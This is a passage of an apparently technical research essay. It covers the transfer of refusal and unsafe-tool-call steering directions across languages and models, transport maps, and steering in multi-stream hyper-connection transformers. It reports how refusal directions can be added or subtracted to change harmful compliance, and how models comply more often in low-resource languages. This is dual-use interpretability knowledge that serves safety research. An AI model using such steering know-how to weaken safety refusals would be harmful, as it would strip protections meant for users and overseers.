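Switching the prompt language keeps the model's weights the same but changes the inputs more than a new set of English prompts would. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied an English refusal direction to prompts in many other languages, then applied directions from three non-English languages across the full set. The directions transferred almost perfectly between languages in which the models already refused harmful requests reliably.

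Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three languages that have little training data. Without any intervention, the model complied with 5 per cent of harmful requests in English, 25 per cent in Belarusian, 88 per cent in Bashkir and 92 per cent in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction had the following effect:

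| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 |

The English direction roughly halved compliance in Bashkir, even though its cosine with the direction estimated from Bashkir prompts was about −0.01 at the layer where Ivanova read both. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect, even in Bashkir. Ivanova's clustering scores suggest this is because the model separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly in Bashkir, where they scored 0.046, compared with 0.356 in English (higher means better separated). If a model barely distinguishes two sets of prompts, the difference between their averages is mostly noise and incidental content. The low cosine is therefore better evidence that the Bashkir direction was poorly estimated than that refusal has no usable direction in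 Bashkir. When she compared every layer, the Bashkir direction came closest to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, well after layer 30, which she had used.

These results come from one model and from machine translations that could be only partly checked. But the same problem could arise with a new architecture. If a new model seldom refuses, the refusal direction extracted from it will probably be poor, however its residual streams are built.

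For a related behaviour, how much of a direction's effect carried over to other languages depended on the model. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction behind unsafe tool calls, in which a model asks external software to do something harmful. They estimated it separately in five languages, including English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. Depending on the model, the cosine between the Portuguese and Spanish directions was 0.83 to 0.95, while English and Hindi were the least aligned pair at 0.41 to 0.82. Subtracting the direction in Llama-3.1-8B reduced unsafe calls by 44 percentage points in the language it came from and by an average of 20 points in the others, so less than half of the effect carried over. The drop between languages was small in Ministral-3-8B, whose directions had the highest average cosine of the three models (0.90), but its effects were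 also the smallest.

### Why separately trained models need a transport map

All the cosines so far compare vectors inside one model or between versions that started from the same weights. For models trained separately, a raw cosine has no meaning, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Let Q be any rotation of the d-dimensional space. Rotate every vector in the stream, and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it:

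x′ = Qx,  W′(read) = W(read) Qᵀ,  W′(write) = Q W(write)

Each block then receives W(read) QᵀQ x = W(read) x, exactly as before, so the model produces the same text. Rescaling a block's input doesn't affect this, because rotation preserves lengths and one can first fold any per-entry scale factors into the read weights. Only the coordinates have changed, so a direction v is now Qv. In two dimensions, a quarter-turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine between the two is 0 even though the two models are functionally identical. The axes that result from real training are not completely random, but nothing makes them match between separate runs.

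A transport map estimates the relation between the two sets of axes from data. The researcher runs both models on the same neutral prompts, records the activation aᵢ in the first and cᵢ in the second, and fits a matrix W and an offset b so that

cᵢ ≈ W aᵢ + b

In the quarter-turn example, one prompt might have the activation (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second, while another has (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Together they determine W, and multiplying v by W gives the correct direction in the second model. The offset drops out because a direction is a difference between two activations:

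(W(a + v) + b) − (Wa + b) = Wv

W need not be a pure rotation. It also need not be square, so it can connect models of different widths. The cosine between Wv and the second model's own direction is informative. However, if activations on the prompts used to fit W hardly vary along v, they provide little information about where W should map v.

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to steering in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, which Bonás and colleagues cite as a precedent for carrying safety interventions from smaller models to larger ones. Oozeer and colleagues learned a map between one layer in each model and judged it by behaviour, according to Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. One such test is to replace an activation in the receiving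 model with its mapped reconstruction and measure the KL divergence between the old and new next-word probabilities. A map can have a small average error and still fail this test if the error affects something that later blocks use.

Bonás and colleagues extended the approach to larger gaps in size. They fitted maps on harmless tool-use prompts, first compressing each model's activations to their 256 main components so the regression had fewer numbers to estimate. They then used these maps to transfer the direction for unsafe calls from Ministral-3-8B to the 14B model, and from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B model. Subtracting the mapped direction reduced unsafe calls by 7.7 percentage points in the 14B model and 35.2 in the 70B model. Random directions of the same strength changed the rates by at most 1.6 points.

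Two of the study's own checks weaken this encouraging result. The reduction in Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which AI judge scored the calls. When the researchers added directions instead of subtracting them, a vector built from shuffled labels changed the rate in that model by 46.5 points, while the mapped direction changed it by 27.5. A shuffled-label vector is still a mixture of real activations, so it probably disturbs a model more than a random vector does. Outperforming random vectors is therefore weak evidence that a specific concept has transferred.

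### Matching the layers

Using a transport map also requires deciding which layers correspond. The usual rule is relative depth, which pairs layer 16 of 32 with layer 40 of 80. Terminal matching instead counts layers back from the output. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer in each model by how well a probe predicted unsafe calls. This paired layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B with layer 78 of 80 in the 70B model, whereas relative depth would have given roughly layer 65. For Ministral, it paired source layer 21 of 34 with receiving layer 20 of 40, which is earlier than the layer of about 25 that relative depth would have given.

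Sudakov and colleagues dropped the assumption that each layer has one partner. Their method, MATCHA, takes the last token's activation at every source layer and predicts the activation at every target layer in two steps:

```
source activations           mixed by layer             target activations
(source layers × D_s)  ──►  (target layers × D_s)  ──►  (target layers × D_t)
                     layer map α              feature map
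```

The layer map uses attention. The method learns one query vector for each target layer, which stays the same for every prompt, and computes a key vector for each source layer by multiplying that layer's activation by a learned matrix. Comparing queries with keys gives

α = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √m)

Here Q holds the queries (it is no longer a rotation), K holds the keys, and m is their length. Each row of α lists how much every source layer contributes to one target layer, and the softmax makes the weights in a row positive and sum to one. A row of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), for instance, gives the most weight to the second of three source layers. Because the keys depend on the activations, the weights can change from prompt to prompt.

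The feature map then converts the mixture αX, where X is the source model's stack of activations, into the target model's coordinates. It multiplies the mixture by one matrix W, shared by all layers, to get Z = αXW, then adds a small neural network's correction, FF(Z). Sudakov and colleagues trained both steps together to minimise the squared error of the predicted activations, after rescaling each layer so that layers with large values would not dominate. The training prompts came from LIMA, a set of about a thousand varied instructions.

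They did this for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. They scored each map by how often the true target activation was the nearest to the prediction among the target model's activations for the 300 test prompts. They also applied a hallucination probe from the target model to the mapped activations. The relative-depth baseline in this table uses the same feature map and training, and differs only in how layers are matched.

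| Source and target | Correct prompt, relative depth | Correct prompt, learned map | Probe AUROC, relative depth | Probe AUROC, learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal depth | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Deeper to shallower | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Shallower to deeper | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The learned layer maps broadly followed layer order from early to late, but each target layer used a range of source layers, and restricting it to one made retrieval clearly worse. The gains were largest between model families. Maps involving Gemma were consistently worse than the rest, and a careless comparison could mistake this ordinary variation for an architectural effect. In a test of refusal interventions, the learned map also transferred more of the effect than the fixed maps did.

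The probe results are weaker than the retrieval results. The hallucination probe's AUROC was below 0.7, even with a map that retrieved the right prompt more than 80% of the time. Retrieval may depend on a prompt's broad topic, whereas a probe needs the map to preserve one particular direction.

### When cosine and behaviour disagree

Even within one model, where cosines are well defined, they can be a poor guide to what a vector does. In the same study of exam hints, Nguyen and colleagues took directions in Qwen-3.5 9B from three sets of exam questions, and a fourth from all three combined. The directions had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other, yet steering had almost no effect on whether the model mentioned the hint in two of the three sets and only a slight effect in the third.

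In Gemma-3 12B, by contrast, the direction from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, steered the model on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, even though its cosine with the MMLU direction was only 0.04. At a single layer, vectors optimised by gradient descent had cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value with the two difference-of-means vectors, but produced comparable effects.

The way a residual stream works can explain these results. Nguyen and colleagues added the BBH vector at layer 3 and read the MMLU direction at layer 10. A vector u added at layer 3 reaches layer 10 as u plus everything the blocks in between wrote in response to it, and that response may well point along the MMLU direction even if u doesn't. At a single layer, two perpendicular vectors can both work for the same reason as those in a refusal cone. Conversely, two vectors can share a large component that doesn't affect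 the later blocks.

The setting in which they tested a vector did predict its effect. Across all three models, a vector's effect on a foreign set of questions had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of that set's own vector, but only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its own set. Part of the 0.97 comes from reusing the same test questions and baseline answers. When they split the questions so that the two measurements shared neither, the correlation fell to about 0.75, partly because the samples were smaller. For the four hints it fell to 0.41, with a wide spread. Still, the pattern suggests checking whether the receiving model's own direction works on the same test before attributing a failed transfer to geometry.

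### What counts as ordinary variation

Without any change of architecture, then, a researcher should be prepared for differences of this size:

| What changes | Agreement between directions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, same layer | average cosine of 0.71 to 0.88 across hints | often similar, even for nearly perpendicular vectors |
| Base to chat | high for truthfulness, low for refusal | refusal transfers well only from chat to base |
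| Post-training method | cosine of 0.72 to 0.8 in late layers for the closest pair in Gemma-2-9B | all three methods reduced harmful compliance |
| Language | cosine from about 0 to 0.95 | from almost no effect to nearly all of it |
| Size, within a family | raw cosine meaningless | reductions of 8 and 35 points after mapping |
| Family | raw cosine meaningless | mapped probes reach an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.7 |

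Given these figures, a cosine of 0.5 between directions from a standard model and a version with a changed architecture would be unremarkable, even if both models had started from the same weights. It would also be unremarkable for the best layer to move by a fifth of the network's depth, or for a transferred direction to have half the effect of the native one. The evidence for an architectural effect would be much stronger if the changed model refused reliably but no direction re-estimated in it controlled refusal at any layer, while the same search succeeded in a matched standard transformer.

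The matched transformer matters because these baselines come from different concepts, models and scoring methods. They also don't include the most useful comparison, between two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. If mapping a direction between two such models loses 30 per cent of its effect, a 30 per cent loss when mapping to a multi-stream model is no evidence that multiple streams caused it.

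## Where to read and add a direction when there are several streams

After choosing a layer and a token in a multi-stream model, a researcher must also choose a stream or combination of streams, and these options are not equivalent. The update rule of hyper-connections determines how an added direction spreads across the streams and how strongly each later block receives it. Researchers still have to measure whether the streams encode a concept along the same vector, because the update rule doesn't determine that.

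### The update rule

For one token, the residual state is a matrix X with n rows, one per stream, and d columns. A block changes it as follows:

X(l+1) = Hres X(l) + Hpostᵀ F(Hpre X(l))

The read map Hpre blends the streams into one input vector for the block F. The write map Hpostᵀ multiplies the block's output, y, by a separate weight for each stream. The mixer Hres replaces each old stream with a weighted sum of all the old streams. The new state is the sum of these two matrices. With one stream (n = 1) and all three maps equal to 1, this is the standard residual update x + F(x).

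| Map | Shape | Allowed values in mHC |
|---|---|---|
| Read map, Hpre | 1 × n | each weight between 0 and 1 |
| Write map, Hpost | 1 × n | each weight between 0 and 2 |
| Mixer, Hres | n × n | no negative entries; every row and column sums to one |

To compute the weights, an mHC model flattens X into one long vector, rescales it to a standard size, multiplies it by learned matrices and adds learned constants. A sigmoid then puts each read weight between 0 and 1, and twice a sigmoid puts each write weight between 0 and 2. Because the weights are computed from X, they change from token to token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same steps but uses A for the read map, B for the mixer and C for the write map.

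The read weights don't have to sum to one. If they are (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1), adding v to every stream adds 1.9v to the block's input. A block writes multiples of the same y to every stream, so each write is a rank-one matrix (*Depth Memory*, 2026). This will matter for testing whether one direction is enough.

### Why the mixer needed a constraint

Over several blocks, the mixers multiply. The part of an early state that reaches block L along the skip path is

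Hres(L−1) ⋯ Hres(l+1) Hres(l) X(l)

In the original HC, the entries of these matrices could take any value, positive or negative, and nothing kept their product close to the identity, so row sums slightly above 1 could compound across blocks. If every row of every mixer summed to 1.1, a signal shared equally by all streams would grow about 3,000-fold over 84 blocks (1.1⁸⁴ ≈ 3,000).

That is about the peak amplification Xie and colleagues measured in their HC model. They multiplied the mixers together and recorded the product's largest absolute row sum, which gives the worst-case amplification of the signal, and its largest absolute column sum, which gives the same for the gradients. Around step 12,000, the model's loss jumped and its gradients became unstable.

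With mHC, the peak was about 1.6. The model exponentiates the mixer's entries to make them positive. It then divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum, and repeats these two divisions 20 times (the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm). The result approaches a doubly stochastic matrix, which meets the constraint exactly. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so it can't amplify the state either.

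The peak is 1.6 rather than 1 because 20 rounds give only an approximation. Each round ends by normalizing the rows, so the row sums should be almost exact and the error should lie in the columns. This fits the paper's observation that the column measure was the one that drifted from 1. Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan (2026), in *go-mHC*, note that the error accumulates with depth, and they construct mixers that are doubly stochastic by design. They tested these mixers in a language model with 30 million parameters.

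The constraint doesn't guarantee stable training either. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test of 230-billion-parameter models at ten times the reference learning rate. The gradient norm spiked to about 1.9 million in the mHC model, but it stayed bounded in a version with the mixers fixed at the identity.

### What the mixer does to a direction

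Suppose a researcher adds c₀v to stream 0, c₁v to stream 1 and so on. With the coefficients collected in a column c, the push is the matrix cvᵀ, and the mixer acts on it like this:

Hres (X + cvᵀ) = Hres X + (Hres c) vᵀ

The mixer multiplies whole streams by single numbers, so it cannot rotate v within the d-dimensional space. It only redistributes the n coefficients of v across the streams. For example, if v represents French text and is added only to the first of four streams, with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), the mixer might change the coefficients to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05, 0), which spreads v across three streams.

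The mHC constraint adds three guarantees about the coefficients:

- Because each column sums to one, the coefficients keep the same total. In the example it is 1 before and after.
- Because each row sums to one, an equal push on all streams stays as it is: (a, a, a, a) goes in and (a, a, a, a) comes out.
- Because no entry is negative, a push towards French can't turn into a push away from it. In the original HC it could, and it could also grow or shrink without limit.

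In a real model, the mixers only approximately preserve the total of a push on a single stream. If a column of their product summed to 1.6, a push of 1 on that stream would end up with a total of 1.6. Pushing all streams equally is safer because it relies on the row sums instead.

The first guarantee also has a useful consequence for the average of the streams, x̄. Averaging both sides of the update rule gives

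x̄(l+1) = x̄(l) + w̄ F(Hpre X(l))

where w̄ is the average write weight. The mixer has dropped out. The average of the streams follows the same addition rule as an ordinary residual stream, except for the factor w̄. But no block necessarily reads the average. A push of (1, −1, 0, 0) leaves it unchanged, yet a block with read weights (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) receives 0.8v.

How strongly a later block k receives a push comes down to one number:

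g = Hpre(k) Hres(k−1) ⋯ Hres(l) c

The push adds gv to the block's input, ignoring what the blocks in between write in response. In a single stream, the added vector persists to the output, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) explains, so g is always 1. With several streams, g can differ from block to block.

The same is true of what the model itself writes. Zhang and colleagues show that, with identity mixers, a block's output reaches a later block multiplied by the inner product of the earlier block's write weights and the later block's read weights. If a block writes with weights (1.5, 0.2, 0, 0), a later block that reads with (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) receives the output at 1.3 times its size, while one that reads with (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6) receives it at 0.02 times. So a concept can be almost absent from one block's input and strong in the next block's.

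All of this depends on each stream having a single weight. The Gated Residual in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next instead weights each entry separately, which rotates the vector a block receives. If v = (1, 1)/√2 and the gate multiplies the two entries by 1 and 0.2, the block receives a vector whose cosine with v is 0.83, although the branches still hold v exactly.

### A toy calculation of how fast a push spreads

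How quickly does a push on one stream become a push on all of them? The simplest case has four streams and a symmetric mixer that moves the same small share e between every pair:

```
         1−3e    e     e     e
          e    1−3e    e     e
Hres  =   e      e   1−3e    e
          e      e     e   1−3e
```

Start with (1, 0, 0, 0) and split it into an equal part, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and a remainder, (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). The mixer leaves the equal part alone and multiplies the remainder by 1 − 4e. After m blocks, the original stream therefore holds

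¼ + ¾ (1 − 4e)^m

and each of the others holds ¼ − ¼ (1 − 4e)^m.

To get a realistic value for e, we can use the identity deviation that Zhao and colleagues measured in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is the average absolute difference between a mixer's 16 entries and those of the identity matrix. In the toy mixer, the four diagonal entries differ by 3e and the other twelve by e, so the deviation is 24e/16 = 1.5e. The measured deviation averaged 0.046 over the 44 blocks in the first half of the network and 0.009 over the 42 in the second half, which gives e = 0.031 and e = 0.006.

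| Blocks passed | Left in the original stream, first half | Left in the original stream, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| All 44 or 42 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

In the first half, the gap between the pushed stream and the others halves about every 5 blocks, and by the end the push is nearly equal on all four streams. In the second half, the gap takes about 29 blocks to halve, and half of the push remains in its original stream at the end of the network. Based on these numbers, the choice of stream matters a lot for a push at mid-depth but hardly affects what late blocks receive from a very early push.

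The toy leaves out several things, and some of them could change the answer completely. One is that real mixers are uneven. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a few early blocks do most of the mixing, and different pairs of streams exchange at different blocks. A single mixer with e = 0.25 equalises the streams by itself. Its identity deviation is 0.375, so one such mixer and 41 identity mixers would also average 0.009, but the share left in the original stream would be 0.25 instead of 0.52. If all the exchange took place between streams 0 and 1, a push on stream 2 would stay there undiminished. Anyone with access to the model can record the actual mixers for the token in question and multiply them together, which gives an exact answer for the skip path.

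The toy model also leaves out how the blocks respond to v. A block that receives gv may write more of v or write something that cancels it. This happens in ordinary transformers too, but with several streams each block would respond to a different g.

A block normalises its input before using it, so the effect of adding a direction depends on the added vector's size relative to everything else in the streams. If the streams grow with depth, the vector has less and less influence even if its coefficients stay the same.

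The weights also depend on the state, so a push can change the maps. If the raw score behind a read weight rises from 0 to 1, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and the block then takes in more of everything in that stream. The derivation above treats the maps as fixed, and researchers can fix them in an experiment. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) ran a 781-million-parameter mHC model once without interference, stored its maps and reused them while they blanked out whole streams. It makes sense to run a steering test twice, first with the stored maps and then with the maps free to respond. If the French text appears only in the second run, adding v to the blocks' inputs wasn't enough, and the change in the maps was part of the cause.

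### When one direction is not enough

So far we have assumed that the researcher already has v and only needs to decide where to add it. Finding v raises a different problem, because the streams may encode the same concept along different vectors.

In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs all the streams from one shared set of features but learns a separate vector for each feature in each stream, so a feature's direction can differ between streams. They then assigned each feature to the stream where its vector was longest. The angles between a feature's vectors would show whether its direction is the same in every stream.

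A difference of means can test this for a single concept without training anything. With several streams, the difference is a matrix:

D = (average of X over positive prompts) − (average of X over negative prompts)

D has n rows and d columns, and each row is the ordinary difference of means for one stream. A singular value decomposition splits it into components of decreasing size:

D = σ₁ a₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ a₂v₂ᵀ + …

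Each v is a unit vector in activation space, each a is a unit vector that lists how strongly each stream uses it, and σ is the component's size. If one direction is enough to describe the difference, σ₁ is far larger than the rest, and the share σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) is close to 1. With four streams it can't fall below ¼. A few small cases with d = 2 show what the share reveals and what it misses:

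| Rows of D, streams 0 to 3 | Share of σ₁² | Average row | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0) | 100% | (1.25, 0) | one direction, used unevenly |
| (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | 89% | (1, 0.25) | one direction covers most of the difference |
| (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | two streams use perpendicular directions |
| (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 100% | (0, 0) | one direction, but opposite signs |

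In the third case, a researcher who uses only the average gets a vector whose cosine with each stream's own direction is 0.71. This vector looks usable but describes neither stream well. In the fourth, the average contains no information about the concept. That could happen if a block writes the same vector y for French and English text but adds it to stream 0 for French and to stream 1 for English. The average then includes y equally for both languages.

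The update rule suggests when to expect a high share. DeepSeek-V4 starts with the same token embedding in all four streams, so any initial difference has rank one and is equal across the streams. If the maps were the same for every prompt, each block would add one component, and the mixers could never raise the rank. The toy mixer would lower it in practice, because it shrinks the differences between rows by a factor of 1 − 4e per block. Strong early mixing therefore favours a single shared direction, but late blocks can write to separate streams and their outputs can stay separate, so the test is most needed in the second half of the network.

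Zhao and colleagues found that whole stream vectors in DeepSeek-V4-Flash typically have a cosine of about 0.4 with one another. This doesn't show whether the streams use the same direction for a given concept. A concept accounts for only a small part of each vector, so two streams could differ in almost everything else and still use the same direction v for French.

A finite sample of prompts adds noise to every row, so σ₂ is never exactly zero. To check whether the second component is real, a researcher can split the prompts in half, take a₂ and v₂ from one half, and compute a₂ᵀD′v₂ with the matrix D′ from the other half. The result should be close to σ₂ if the component is real, and scattered around zero if it is noise.

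Differences in scale between streams can also distort the share. If the vectors in one stream are ten times as long as those in the others, D consists mostly of that stream's row, and the share will be near 100% whatever the others contain. Dividing each row by the typical vector length in its stream and repeating the decomposition shows whether scale caused the high share.

A high share describes the activations but doesn't show that the first component controls the output. Steering in three ways would test this: with the whole matrix D, with σ₁a₁v₁ᵀ alone, and with v₁ added equally to every stream. If all three make the model write French equally well at matched strength, one direction is enough and its distribution over the streams doesn't matter. If only D works, the smaller components also affect whether the model writes French.

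### Choosing a site

The candidates differ in what a researcher can read there and in how far an added vector travels.

| Site | Size | What a reading there captures | What happens to a vector added there |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream | d | that stream's content, whether or not a block uses it | each later block receives it according to its read weights |
| Average of the streams | d | only what doesn't cancel between streams | an equal push on every stream keeps its coefficients |
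| All streams together | n × d | everything, including differences between streams | each stream can get its own vector |
| Block's weighted input | d | what this block works with | it acts on this block only |
| Block's output | d | what this block contributes | it enters the streams with the block's write weights |
| Final combined state | d | what the output step receives | it changes the choice of next token directly |

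A single stream is the easiest site to use by mistake and the hardest to interpret. Stream numbers have no meaning outside one model, since renumbering the streams and rearranging the maps to match gives a model that computes exactly the same thing. A finding such as "stream 2 carries the refusal direction" therefore doesn't transfer from one training run to another. Testing all four streams separately also quadruples the number of candidates, so one is more likely to do well on the validation prompts by luck.

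The block's weighted input is usually the best place to read a direction. It excludes streams that the block ignores, so a probe on it can't pick up French from a stream that nothing reads. Recording this vector directly is better than calculating it from D. The read weights vary between prompts, so the average of Hpre X generally differs from the average of Hpre times the average of X.

A block's input and output are also the only sites that mean the same thing in an ordinary transformer and an mHC model. If the models have the same width, a block in either one takes in d numbers and puts out d numbers. Comparing the models at these sites avoids having to decide which of the four mHC streams corresponds to the ordinary transformer's single residual stream.

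A vector added at a block's input, however, directly affects only that block. Later blocks receive only the resulting change in the block's output, so this is not the multi-stream version of ordinary steering. A null result at this site could simply mean that intervening on one block wasn't enough.

The closest equivalent to adding a direction in a single-stream model is adding it equally to all streams. Suppose early blocks read the streams with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) and late blocks with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6), a caricature of the shift in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the mixers leave the streams unchanged, adding 1 unit of the direction to stream 0 gives the early blocks 0.8 and the late blocks 0.1. Adding 0.25 to every stream uses the same total and gives both 0.4. The effect is weaker in the early blocks but doesn't depend on guessing the right stream.

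A comparison of strengths needs to state whether it matches the pushes by total or by length. Those four pushes of 0.25 have the same total as the single push, but their combined length in the full state is 0.5, half that of the single push. The choice of measure can change which site seems to work better.

A block's output is the other good place to add a vector. The model distributes the added vector across the streams just as it does the block's own output, which later blocks learned to read during training. The addition persists along the skip path, and with fixed maps it has rank one. However, the write weights may favour streams that the relevant later blocks hardly read. Bosco and Srinivasan's working refusal direction came from this kind of site, though in a different type of architecture.

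The final combined state is mainly useful for reading a direction. No block follows it, so a vector added there can only make particular words more or less likely. Reading it requires merging the streams as the model does. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu et al., 2024) sums them. According to *HyperDFlash* (Lin, Peng et al., 2026), DeepSeek-V4 instead computes a separate gate between 0 and 1 for each stream from the current state. Replacing these gates with a plain average would give a vector that the output step never receives.

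Lin and colleagues faced this question when they built a drafter, a small model that guesses several tokens ahead for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to check. A generic version compressed the four streams with a newly learned matrix of 67 million numbers. Their own version read the streams just before the merge and combined them with a copy of the model's gates, which has only 65,000 numbers. In the model's non-thinking mode, the average accepted length rose from 2.14 to 3.69 tokens. They also changed the layer they read from and the training objective, so the gates may account for only part of the gain.

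The same difficulty affects the logit lens, which applies the output step to an intermediate state to see which word is most likely at that point. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* applies it to each stream separately, while a LessWrong post, *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, tries one stream and then sums of streams. Neither merges the streams as DeepSeek-V4 does. Using the model's own gates would come closer to that merge, but the model learned them for the state after the last block, so they may weight earlier states badly.

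The implementation can limit where a direction can be read or added. To save memory traffic, Zhang and colleagues' SimpleHC design computes the weights for four consecutive blocks at once and updates the full four-stream state only after the fourth. The full state is therefore unavailable between blocks within a group, but the block inputs and outputs are still available, as is the state at the boundary between groups. A direction added to the streams at that boundary can change the weights of all four following blocks, whereas one added to a block's output can't change any weights until the next group begins.

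## What trained multi-stream models do with their streams

The update rule allows training to spread a concept evenly over the streams, confine it to one, or place it in different streams at different depths. In the trained models that researchers have measured, the streams seldom contribute equally. In the smallest models, one stream contributes most of the signal through nearly the whole network. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is hundreds of times larger, a typical block relies mainly on about two streams, and the leading stream changes with depth.

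### Which streams the blocks use

For *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov trained two language models with four streams each. One had 12 layers and 120 million parameters, and the other had 24 layers and 360 million. Both models used mHC-lite, a variant of mHC that builds each mixer as a weighted average of permutation matrices, so the mixer's rows and columns each sum to exactly one.

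In the 12-layer model, stream 2 soon supplied most of the blocks' input and received most of their output, and in the deeper layers its vectors grew much longer than those of the other streams. These effects probably reinforce each other, because a stream that receives more output grows longer vectors, which contribute more to the next input even if the stream's read weight stays the same. In a comparison of mHC models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 streams, the imbalance was strongest with 2 streams and still visible with 16.

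Zhao and colleagues found a different arrangement in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran 512 English web passages through the model and recorded the read and write weights at all 86 blocks. To summarise a block, they turned its weights into shares p that sum to one and computed an effective number of streams:

n_eff = 1 / (p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

The effective number is 1 if one stream has all the weight and 4 if the streams have equal weight. It averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. A value near 2 can come from two equal streams or from one clearly dominant stream. Shares of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) give exactly 2, and shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give 1.9. The formula also ignores the length of each stream's vector, so a stream with a small weight could still contribute a lot if its vector is long.

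The clearer difference from the small models is that no stream leads in every layer. The leading stream changes in steps, and among blocks of the same type, 62.5 per cent of neighbouring layers share one. The leading stream depends little on the token. On average, 87 per cent of the tokens in a passage shared a leading stream for reading, and 90.5 per cent shared one for writing. A researcher could therefore map the leading streams once on ordinary text, then check that the map also holds for the test prompts.

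At 38 per cent of the blocks, the stream with the largest read weight differed from the one with the largest write weight, so reading and writing need separate maps. For example, a block might detect French mainly from stream 0 and write its result mainly to stream 2.

The smaller weights matter too. Zhao and colleagues kept only the largest weights for each token, rescaled them to the original total, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Keeping three weights raised perplexity by less than 3 per cent, but keeping two raised it by 12 per cent for reading and 14 per cent for writing. With two write weights, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.8 to 58.2 per cent, although scores on five other benchmarks changed by no more than 1.3 points. Small errors may have accumulated on GSM8K because the model has to write out a solution,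 whereas the other benchmarks offer fixed options. Tests of steering should therefore use generated text, because multiple-choice answers may not reveal the damage from ignoring the weaker streams.

Models that gain their streams after pretraining may not develop a dominant stream. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) reports limited evidence of one in this setting. In experiments that involved removing one stream at a time, the stream that mattered most depended on the prompt.

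### Where the features are

Read weights show which streams a block uses, but not which concepts the streams contain. Alimaskina and colleagues used their crosscoder to identify those concepts. Researchers usually apply crosscoders to activations from several layers, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, but this one covered the four streams at one layer.

For each token, the crosscoder produces one list of feature strengths, a, in which most entries are zero and none is negative. A separate matrix for each stream then turns this list into a reconstruction of that stream:

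x̂(s) = D(s) a

Column i of D(s) is the vector that represents feature i in stream s. If a feature for French text has a strength of 2, it adds twice its column for each stream to that stream's reconstruction. Its column might be long in stream 2 and almost zero in stream 0. Alimaskina and colleagues assigned each feature to the stream where its column was longest, at every second layer of the 12-layer model. In the earliest layers, most features were assigned to stream 3. From layer 4 onwards, most were assigned to stream 2, which also dominated reading and writing.

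This suggests that features concentrate in one stream, but the method can exaggerate how much. A feature with column lengths of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 counts entirely towards the first stream, although it is present almost equally in all four. Stream 2 also has much longer vectors than the others, so unless the streams are rescaled first, features will tend to have longer columns there even if every stream encodes them equally clearly. The crosscoder result is therefore not fully independent of the difference in vector length. The assignments also use only column lengths, so they don't show whether a feature has the same direction in every stream.

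Why would one stream take over? Because the streams start as identical copies, nothing gives any of them a particular role, and a small early advantage may decide which one dominates. Alimaskina and colleagues tested this by making the copies slightly different from the start. Their method, Learned Stream Scaling, multiplies each copy entry by entry by its own learned vector:

x(s) = x ⊙ h(s)

The entries of h(s) start close to uniform. In the 12-layer model this adds only 4 × 768 = 3,072 parameters. The streams became much closer in length, and perplexity on held-out web text fell from 26.22 to 25.65 in the smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.29 in the larger one. The dominance of one stream therefore seems to depend at least partly on how training begins.

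They reported no crosscoder results for the modified models, so we don't know whether the features spread out along with the vector lengths. The change could also make directions harder to compare between streams, because scaling a vector's entries by different amounts rotates it. A concept already present in the token embeddings would then start out along a slightly different direction in each stream.

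### How much the streams exchange

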